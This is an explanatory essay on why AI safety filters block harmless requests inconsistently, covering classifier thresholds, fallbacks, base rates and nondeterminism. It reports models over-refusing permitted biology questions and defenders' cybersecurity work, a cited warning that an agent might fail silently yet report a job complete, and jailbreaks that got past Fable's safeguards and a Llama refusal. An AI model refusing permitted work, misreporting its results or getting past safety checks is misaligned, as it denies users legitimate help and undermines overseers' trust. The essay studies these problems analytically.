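# Why AI safety filters are inconsistent on ordinary requests, and how far outsiders can evaluate changes to them

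## What a safety filter is and what an outsider can see of it

Companies that sell access to AI models usually add a safety filter, a set of automated checks that can stop, replace or redirect an answer. The checks rely on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that score a request or an answer for a type of harm, such as help with biological weapons, and trigger the filter when the score passes a limit. These filters stop dangerous requests but also some harmless ones, and they sometimes treat near-identical requests differently. A company can also change them without renaming the product.

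In June 2026 a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had announced the day before, "What is protein?" The filter routed the question to a less capable model. By the time Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* appeared, the same question got a normal answer. An outsider can't tell from one question asked twice whether Anthropic had changed something in between or an unchanged system had handled the question differently the second time.

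### One question on its way through the system

Such a question passes through several stages. The description below combines several companies' documentation, and a given service may lack a stage or run the stages in a different order.

The first check may be on the account rather than the question. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. If an app's developer sends OpenAI an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible. OpenAI has a similar system for cybersecurity, and its *Cybersecurity checks* says the system may occasionally flag legitimate work while the company is still calibrating it.

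Next, the service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's words and that the user normally cannot read. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose after release, did not measure the content of system prompts because outsiders cannot inspect it.

An input classifier then scores the request, which may include far more than the typed sentence. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, connected apps and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If a student asks about protein with a virology paper attached, the classifier receives the paper as well as the question.

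If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which has also been trained to decline some requests. A refusal is a reply in which the main model declines all or part of a request in its own words. Partial refusals can be hard to recognise. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe or limited answers instead of flat refusals, a method it calls safe completions. The user's account can affect refusals too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra describes training that makes the model refuse more readily, and on a wider range of topics, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

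Finally, an output classifier scores the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* warns that a block can come before any text appears or partway through the answer, and advises developers to discard partial answers.

The biology question can therefore end in an answer, a refusal, an error or a fallback. In a fallback, the service sends the flagged request to a less capable model than the one the user chose, as happened to "What is protein?". Fallbacks predate Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI sent suspicious traffic from an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the weaker GPT-5.2. A block is any case where the filter stops a request or sends it to a fallback.

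### Two kinds of error and one threshold

An ordinary request is one that a reasonable reader of the provider's published policy would say is permitted. "What is protein?" is clearly one, so the downgrade in June was a false positive, meaning that the filter blocked an ordinary request. A false negative occurs when the filter allows a request that the policy forbids. For example, someone might ask how to make a pathogen more contagious in words innocent enough to get a low score.

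How often each error occurs depends partly on the threshold, the score at which the filter acts. Suppose a classifier gives the protein question 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the disguised pathogen question 0.6. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter correctly allows the first and blocks the second. At 0.1 it blocks both, and at 0.7 it blocks neither. Moving the threshold alone makes one error rarer and the other more common, so a company has to improve the classifier to reduce both.

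Google's documentation for its Gemini models, *Safety and content filters*, includes an example in which a developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter scores the answer 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, and grades both as "medium". The developer has chosen the strictest threshold, so the filter blocks the answer. The same answer would pass under the setting that blocks only "high" grades.

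### Why a refusal and a block look alike

A company can change its filter without changing the model, or the model without changing the filter, so anyone who wants to trace a change has to know which of the two rejected a request. The terminology makes this harder. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the response's "stop reason" field, which records why the output ended, is set to "refusal", a word that could also describe the model declining.

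Anthropic's documentation has also changed. In *Handle streaming refusals*, the stop reason "refusal" belongs to classifiers, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text and a request that fails basic validation produces an error. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site dated 9 June, wrote instead that classifier blocks and model refusals both carry that stop reason, and that an accompanying policy category identifies the classifier. The category can be empty, so a developer who relied on the June guide and received a "refusal" with no category could not have known whether the model or the filter was responsible.

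An outsider using a chat window has less information. After a fallback, the second model has its own safeguards and may also decline, so one harmless question can be blocked and then refused. A company can also choose not to show users that a filter has acted. Anthropic at first planned to give subtly worse answers, without notice, to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic replaced this plan with a visible fallback a day after the announcement, following an outcry among researchers.

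### What reaches each kind of outsider

A chat user sees text and perhaps a notice. On Fable 5, the notice says that the model has switched, and a label names the model that answered. The conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. In ChatGPT, the first sign may be a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the answer either continues after the check or does not appear, and that the notice alone does not mean the user has broken the rules. An earlier version of the page quoted the messages users see. One reads "This content can’t be shown". An older one tells users that their conversations have "multiple flags for possible biological safety risk", which refers to past activity but does not show how the current question contributed.

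Customers of the API, the interface through which programs call a model, get structured signals:

| Event | What the API customer receives |
|---|---|
| Filter stops a request (Anthropic) | A response with the web's ordinary success code, the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category, which may be empty |
| Fallback model answers (Anthropic) | The name of the model that answered, usually a marker at the handover, and a usage record for each attempt |
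| Main model declines (Anthropic) | Ordinary text |
| Suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a limit (OpenAI) | An error with the code "cyber_policy" |
| Provider has cut off an end user (OpenAI) | An "identifier blocked" error on all later GPT-5 requests |
| Filter blocks a prompt (Google) | A reason code, in some cases only "other" or "unspecified" |
| Filter blocks an answer (Google) | A finish reason such as "safety", and no answer text |

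These signals are coarse. Anthropic has five named categories, and a block on the protein question would presumably be labelled "bio". That label would identify the policy area but not how far the question exceeded the limit. Some signals also disappear. After a fallback, Anthropic's API can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns have no handover marker because no model declined them, so only the model name and the usage record show the switch.

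A researcher can collect the same signals in bulk by repeatedly sending a fixed set of prompts, called a panel, to calculate how often each verdict occurs and compare the rates from week to week. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains software for such tests that records a classifier's decline and every policy category that triggered it.

Testing a filter with many queries can also produce misleading results. Anthropic stores its routing decision as a fingerprint of the conversation so far and shares it across the customer's organisation. A researcher who repeats a conversation within the hour, with fallbacks switched on, may therefore get the earlier routing and mistake it for a new decision. The signals can also change. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that if a request was blocked before any output, the streamed response began with the fallback model's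 text and no marker. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the marker comes first. A script that counted markers could have recorded a jump in fallbacks even though the filter had not changed.

### What stays hidden

The documented responses from the biology and cybersecurity filters around the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models don't show any of these outsiders the classifier's score, the threshold or the version of the filter. By contrast, Google can return probability and severity scores for four kinds of content (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content) and lets customers set the thresholds. It also ties this filter to the model version and commits to not updating it for a model already released. On recent Gemini models, however, the filter is off by default and returns no scores while it is off. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes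 severity levels, from "safe" to "high", for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Providers can evidently return such information for some harms, but scores for biology and cybersecurity might also help an attacker find wording that stays below the threshold, which gives providers a reason to treat those filters differently.

Customers receive a model name, but it is limited evidence of which system they are using. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed, dated version of a model. Others are aliases, which can point to different snapshots over time. Abraham and Bucknall show that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even with a dated name, customers have to trust the provider. In a sample of nine providers, Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check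 that the model weights, system prompt and classifier settings behind a name match those the company evaluated.

The filters applied to a request can also depend on the surface, the route by which a user reaches the model, which may be a chat app, a coding tool, the provider's own API or a cloud host. OpenAI applies different cybersecurity safeguards in its API and in its coding tool Codex. Google runs an additional classifier on requests to Anthropic's models on its cloud platform. This classifier looks for images of child sexual abuse, and Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes it as separate from Anthropic's own filters. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with the cloud hosts to follow. For a time, then, the protein question could have gone through the old classifier on one surface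 and the new one on another.

A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date. Anthropic's August notice dated that update but did not name the classifier's version, so the update was partly silent by this definition. A user who kept a log could match a shift in results to the date, but could not tell from the notice which classifier had handled a given request.

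### Who wants to know

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a diabetes researcher complained that Astra ran an extra check at every turn and occasionally blocked benign requests. The researcher planned to go back to Claude once their patience ran out. One angry post can't show how often this happens, but it does show that these filters can affect which tool a researcher chooses for months of work. The alternative is also limited, since Anthropic does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research.

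A block on Anthropic's API arrives as a successful response, so developers who monitor only errors will miss it, and their app's quality may drop without an alert. If a fallback model answers part of a researcher's test, the results recorded under the requested model come from a mixture of two models. Regulators use published safety evaluations as evidence about the product people use, but Abraham and Bucknall argue that an undisclosed change to a classifier or routing rule can mean the evaluations no longer describe that product, even if the model stays the same.

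All of them must ask whether the filter has changed and whether the change was an improvement. The protein episode is not enough to answer either question. Two verdicts on one prompt are too few to establish a change. And a filter that has stopped blocking the word "protein" may also have begun to let through requests it should block, which outsiders have much less opportunity to test.

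## Why filters block harmless requests

A safety filter can block a question like "What is protein?" even if its classifier is accurate. Accurate classifiers still make some mistakes, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low error rate can block many harmless requests. Companies also block some harmless requests on purpose.

### Few harmful requests, many false positives

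Whoever sets a filter's threshold decides how many false positives to accept in return for catching more harmful requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The invented figures below show what a company might find if it tried three thresholds on the same classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
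|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 | about 100 (0.01%) | 56% |
| Middle | 95 of 100 | about 300 (0.03%) | 76% |
| Low | 99 of 100 | about 1,000 (0.1%) | 91% |

At the low threshold, the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Because 999,900 of the requests are harmless, the filter wrongly blocks about 1,000 of them while correctly blocking 99 harmful ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. When a test screens for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the test is good.

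The share of blocked requests that are harmless therefore depends on how many harmful requests come in, as well as on the classifier. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the low threshold would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly block 990 harmless ones, so only 9% of blocks would be mistakes. An outsider who learns that most blocked requests were harmless therefore can't conclude that the classifier is poor. Even the company can only estimate how many harmful requests it receives, because it doesn't see all the ones its checks miss.

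### How small rates add up over a session

People usually send several requests in one sitting, and a coding agent may send hundreds. If the filter wrongly flags each harmless request with probability q, and its verdicts are independent, all k requests in a session pass with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is then 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.1%, that is about 4.9% for 50 requests and about 18% for 200.

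A filter's verdicts within a session are correlated, because the requests tend to concern the same subject and Anthropic's checks also cover attached files and stored memory. A session about virology may trigger the filter at almost every turn, while one about tax law never does. Because of this clustering, a given number of flagged requests affects fewer sessions but disrupts each of them much more.

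### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and that early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, which would measure how often the safeguards trigger on harmless requests.

For one thing, the announcement's figures are per session, and it doesn't give a typical session length. By the formula above, a filter that triggers in 5% of sessions could be flagging about 0.1% of requests if each session has 50 requests, or about 1% if each has five.

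The figures also include every block, mistaken or not. A session blocked over a request for working malware counts the same as one blocked over a question about protein. To calculate a false-positive rate, Anthropic would have to judge which requests were harmless, then divide the number wrongly blocked by the total number of harmless requests. The launch figure is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, because it includes every session with a block.

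Finally, the figure is an average over all users. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and the filter blocks all of those and nothing else. The average would be 3%, well within Anthropic's figure, but a biologist would get a fallback every time. Fable's launch policy was close to this, since Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that Fable would for the time being fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry.

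### How a classifier learns what to block

Anthropic's researchers have described their method in two papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. In their chemical-weapons example, forbidden content includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while allowed content includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

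They then had a language model without safety training write requests across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks, prompting tricks for getting past safeguards. After adding harmless text collected from contractors, they trained language models to distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

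Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds last. They tried many combinations for the input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the system could flag at most 5% of single-turn requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. If the allowed list leaves out a harmless topic, the classifier may see few examples of acceptable requests about it. Sharma and colleagues report that refining this list reduced false positives. Synthetic requests may also differ from what people type, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Because the 2025 input classifier learned to block attempts at coded communication, it might misclassify a harmless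 cipher puzzle as an attack.

A long answer, like a long session, gives an output classifier many chances to raise a false alarm, because the classifier can stop the answer at any point while the model is writing it. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and needs very little compute. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens (short pieces of text) so that one stray high score would not be enough to block a whole answer.

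In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The filter then acts on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe alone uses some computing time but doesn't block the request, so the company can make the first stage very sensitive.

### Refusal rates on real traffic

Both papers measured how often their systems would stop real requests to Claude:

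| System | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Claude.ai | About 44% refused |
| Improved method with the prototype's constitution, 2025 | Claude.ai | About 1.74% false positives |
| Improved method, chemical weapons only, 2025 | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Two-stage system with probe, 2026 | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries | 0.05% flagged |

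The prototype's 44% is the kind of result a company can get if it cares only about stopping attacks. Sharma and colleagues built it to withstand a jailbreaking contest and accepted that it was impractical. The 0.38-point increase in the chemical-weapons test amounts to about 19 conversations in 5,000, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, where one would expect a chemical-weapons classifier to make mistakes.

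The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a company runs a filter on real traffic without letting it affect the answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries". But the paper's figure covers all queries, so the rate on harmless ones could be anything up to about 0.05%.

The same summary describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison is doubtful because the earlier 0.38 points came from a sample of conversations, each of which can contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design on production traffic and got 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but attackers found more serious weaknesses in them.

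None of these rates can be applied to Fable 5. The two papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor. At launch, the classifiers also covered most of biology and chemistry. The difference between 0.05% of queries and "less than 5%" of sessions reflects different units, a longer list of subjects and a decision to block more.

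### The safety margin

Anthropic explained that decision on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, expecting to block more harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones. This would be like moving from the middle row to the bottom row of the invented table above.

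The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, which may get a probably harmless request past the filter but not a clearly dangerous one. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by then as minor in this sense. In one of them, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the filter kept little from attackers when it blocked this work. However, Anthropic had an interest in calling a bypass of its own product minor.

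The US government took the bypass more seriously and applied export controls to Fable on 12 June. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. A false positive usually only annoys a customer, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to prefer false positives to false negatives, apart from any concern about attacks. The classifier it trained in response to the bypass flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one.

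A wide margin only partly explains why filters block harmless biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that the company intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier that stopped "What is protein?" may therefore have been working as Anthropic intended, although the company still counts such blocks as false positives. If the written rules forbid a whole subject, adjusting the threshold won't be enough to fix these blocks, and the company has to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did that summer.

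Anthropic uses such broad rules because beneficial and harmful biology can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Cybersecurity now seems to be the harder area for Anthropic's filters. As of September 2026, Anthropic lists biology, distillation and frontier model development as the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but doesn't give the rates. It charges customers for requests blocked before any output in those three categories, but not in others.

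### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers use the same tools and words, so their requests are hard to tell apart. The best numbers on this come from the AI company Scale AI, but they cover refusals by the main models themselves, not blocks by a separate filter. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests, all made by defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

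The models refused 12.2% of the requests, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They refused most often on system hardening, which means configuring a system so that it is harder to break into:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues also compared requests with and without any of eleven attack-related terms, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a listed term and 11.2% of those that didn't. But the overall refusal rate implies that only about one request in twenty contained a listed term, so more than four in five refusals must have been of requests without one.

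In another test, Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from different features of the requests. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the listed terms and claims of authorization together scored 0.57, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. This also suggests that the models reacted more to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than to particular words.

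The models refused defenders more often when the defenders said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", against 11.6% of the rest. This could be because students mentioned their authorization when they were asking for something riskier, so the researchers removed the claim from the requests while keeping the task. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

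In one case, Llama refused to help write a program that tries default passwords across a network when the student explained that it was for a cybersecurity competition try-out. It helped when the reworded request called this a "cybersecurity challenge". One possible reason is that models have learned to distrust claims of authorization because attackers often make them falsely. The evidence is limited, because the rewording also changed other details and the paper reports no comparison with resending the original prompts unchanged.

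The refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to", and they included vague or evasive answers as well as flat refusals. When three of them checked 200 answers by hand, the search had labelled 50% as refusals, but at least two of the three reviewers agreed on only 35%. If the errors are spread fairly evenly, the differences between kinds of request are more informative than the rates. A separate classifier trained on examples of attacks could well have the same trouble with defenders' requests, but we can't tell from this study how often.

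### Whether broad blocking is justified

Critics in security and biology object that these mistakes fall on the people with the best reasons to ask. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell et al., 2026) compares refusals to an attack that makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. Defenders who work within approved systems must accept the refusals, while attackers can use models without safeguards. The problem may be worse for automated agents. A person can rephrase a rejected request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to a break-in might fail silently and report the job as complete.

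Biologists and doctors complained about Fable in particular. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected posts from the days after the model's return in July. Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, shared a screenshot in which Fable seemed to decline a question about the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and called the safeguards nonsense. Another user had trouble with a question about mitochondria. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

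Anthropic replied in August that a narrower biology filter would have taken more research, and that waiting for it would have delayed the general release by "weeks or months". With the broad filter, people working in other fields got Fable sooner, and people with biology questions got an answer from a less capable model. This is a good defence of the broad filter over a delay, because Unutmaz would have been using the less capable model anyway if Anthropic had held Fable back.

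Instead of delaying Fable, Anthropic could also have released it with a narrower filter and accepted more risk. It rejected that option because its tests indicated that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find anywhere else, with potentially catastrophic results. Much of the case for broad blocking in biology depends on this claim, which outsiders can't easily check.

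The case for the filter is weaker for routine security work. Campbell's argument assumes that attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. If attackers can't get Fable's abilities anywhere else, the filter denies them those abilities, and defenders keep the tools they already had. But Anthropic's own tests after the Amazon report showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. For requests like those, the filter mainly hinders defenders, and its remaining benefit is as a buffer around more dangerous requests.

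In the invented table, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 700 more harmless ones, or about 175 for each extra catch. If answering one of those harmful requests could have helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, it seems reasonable for 175 students to get their biology answers from a weaker model. It is much harder to justify interrupting 175 debugging sessions to block a request that any other model would have fulfilled.

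Critics and Anthropic agree that checking who the user is, instead of relying on the prompt, is a partial remedy. Campbell wants systems to treat authorization as a separate signal, since anyone can type "I'm authorized". Anthropic runs verification programmes that give approved security and biology professionals looser safeguards. These programmes are for professionals, so students with everyday biology questions depend on improvements to the classifier, such as the August update. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on educational questions after that update.

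## Why the same request gets different verdicts

A filter can block a question and let the same question through a minute later, even if the company has changed nothing. Two students who ask the same thing in different words can also get different results, one a fallback and the other a normal answer. Some of these differences are faults, and others are deliberate.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

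In the simplest case, someone sends the same text twice and gets different verdicts. A student asks "What is protein?" twice in a minute, each time in a new conversation, and gets one fallback and one normal answer. No sensible policy would allow and forbid the same question at the same time, so one of the verdicts must be wrong.

Rewording can also change the verdict. The student might get a fallback for "How do viruses get into cells?" and an answer for "How does a virus infect a cell?" If the policy permits both questions, blocking one is an error. But rewording often changes the request too. Someone who adds "step by step" to a question about growing bacteria is asking for a procedure instead of an explanation, so a different verdict may be reasonable.

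A filter may also treat two similar requests differently. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in The Register, lists bug reports that users filed just after Claude Fable 5 launched. One user complained that Fable wouldn't help edit a résumé for an "Application Security Architect". Fable would presumably have edited an accountant's résumé, which is the same task. A company may accept such differences to keep a safety margin, but the job applicant has still asked for something the policy permits.

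Finally, the same text can get different verdicts in different products or accounts, and companies often intend this. A virologist who has looser safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and a student may get different verdicts on the same question about growing a virus. It would be a fault if the difference came from something irrelevant, such as the name of a database the student had connected to the app.

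### How often two identical tries disagree

A prompt's block probability, p, is the share of tries the filter would block if someone sent the prompt many times under the same conditions. If two tries are independent, the filter blocks the first and passes the second with probability p(1 − p), and does the reverse with the same probability, so the chance that the verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p). With five independent tries, the chance that the verdicts aren't all the same is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

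| Block probability p | Two tries disagree | Five tries don't all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% |

Two tries of the same prompt disagree most often when p, the chance of a block, is 0.5, and less often as p approaches 0 or 1. A prompt that the filter blocks 98% of the time gets mixed verdicts as rarely as one it blocks 2% of the time. Two matching verdicts are weak evidence that a filter is consistent. At p = 0.1, both tries pass 81% of the time, and the user then sees no sign that the filter blocks one try in ten.

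The formula assumes that one try doesn't affect the next, which isn't true when Anthropic's API reuses an earlier routing decision for a quick repeat.

You can't tell from an overall block rate how often verdicts would change on a second run. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 100 prompts. If every prompt has a 10% chance of being blocked, about 18 verdicts will differ between two runs. If the filter always blocks the same ten prompts and never blocks the other ninety, no verdicts will differ.

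A June 2026 test of Fable's filter has this problem. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the pseudonymous seconds0, sent 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, once each. The filter blocked 43 of them, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
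| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked chemistry questions asked how many phases can be in equilibrium in a mixture of three components. Six other chemistry questions passed. The filter may have blocked the same nine questions every time, which would mean it treats similar requests differently. Or each of the fifteen questions may have had about a 0.6 chance of being blocked, so about seven verdicts would have changed on a second run. seconds0 tried each question only once and so couldn't tell which explanation was right.

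seconds0 found it odd that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. Since Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology blocked, the fifteen blocked school questions are what one would expect, and the four virology questions that passed are the surprise. But the difference between the subjects may be chance. If the filter were equally likely to block either subject, all four passes would fall in the same subject about one time in ten.

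### Random choices in the answer

Language models usually write with some randomness. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely one.

This randomness can change an output classifier's verdict, because the classifier reads the model's answer, which varies. If a user asks "What is protein?", the model may write about diet on one try and mention on another that some snake toxins are proteins. The second answer might score higher for biological harm. An input classifier's verdict on the first message of a conversation isn't affected, because the classifier reads the same text each time. Its verdicts on later messages can vary, because earlier answers become part of what it reads.

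Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't remove the variation, although in theory it should. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025). Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

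A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to save time. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The calculations may therefore differ slightly when a user sends the same prompt at a quiet moment and again at a busy one. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

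To see how much this matters, He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers started to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

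The fix makes the service slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two consistent versions, though He attributed much of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

He didn't test safety filters, but the same effect could change their verdicts in two ways. An output classifier may receive a different answer to the same request, which is more likely when answers are long because they have more points at which they can diverge. The classifier is also a neural network running on a busy server, so its score for identical text might vary slightly.

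In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for near-ties, prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, and found them easily on most of the commercial services they tested. They also list causes of variation unrelated to load, such as the type of chip or a routing error that sends a request to a misconfigured server. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. During such a fault, two people who send the same text at the same moment may be using differently configured systems.

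### Scores close to the threshold

Small variations in a classifier's score rarely change the verdict. Suppose the filter blocks at 0.50 and the score for the same request varies by up to 0.01 between tries. A request that usually scores 0.20 will always pass. Only requests that usually score between about 0.49 and 0.51 can get both verdicts.

The number of inconsistent verdicts therefore depends on how much the score for the same request varies and how many requests score close to the threshold. The position of the threshold also determines who is affected. With a wide safety margin, the threshold falls among requests that are very likely harmless, so verdicts vary on those requests. If the company narrows the margin, verdicts vary on more doubtful requests instead, so a student is less likely to notice the inconsistency and a professional virologist is more likely to.

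The best measurements of this pattern among these sources are of refusals by the models themselves. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 prompts. Each model received every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed (the number that determines the random draws) each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or complying. A prompt "flipped" if its answers didn't all get the same label.

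| Model | Flipped at temperature 0 (5 tries) | Flipped at temperature 1 (5 tries) | Flipped across all temperatures (20 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These rates are higher than the chance that someone who asks twice gets two different verdicts, because five or twenty tries offer more opportunities for a mismatch. They also depend on the use of three labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over twenty tries fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. A filter that either blocks a request or doesn't is closer to this two-label version.

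Some of the flips were labelling errors by the judge. Larsen looked at the prompts whose five answers at temperature zero were identical, character for character, so any difference in their labels had to be the judge's error. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero were spurious. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such prompts. Larsen couldn't run this check on the other two models, and the check can't detect labelling errors on answers that differ by even one character.

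All 876 prompts come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, so a flip means that a model sometimes helped with a harmful request and sometimes refused it. Larsen didn't test how often a model refuses an ordinary question that it normally answers, and ran the models without a filter. So 5% and 24% are not valid estimates of how often a filter like Fable's gives mixed verdicts on ordinary requests.

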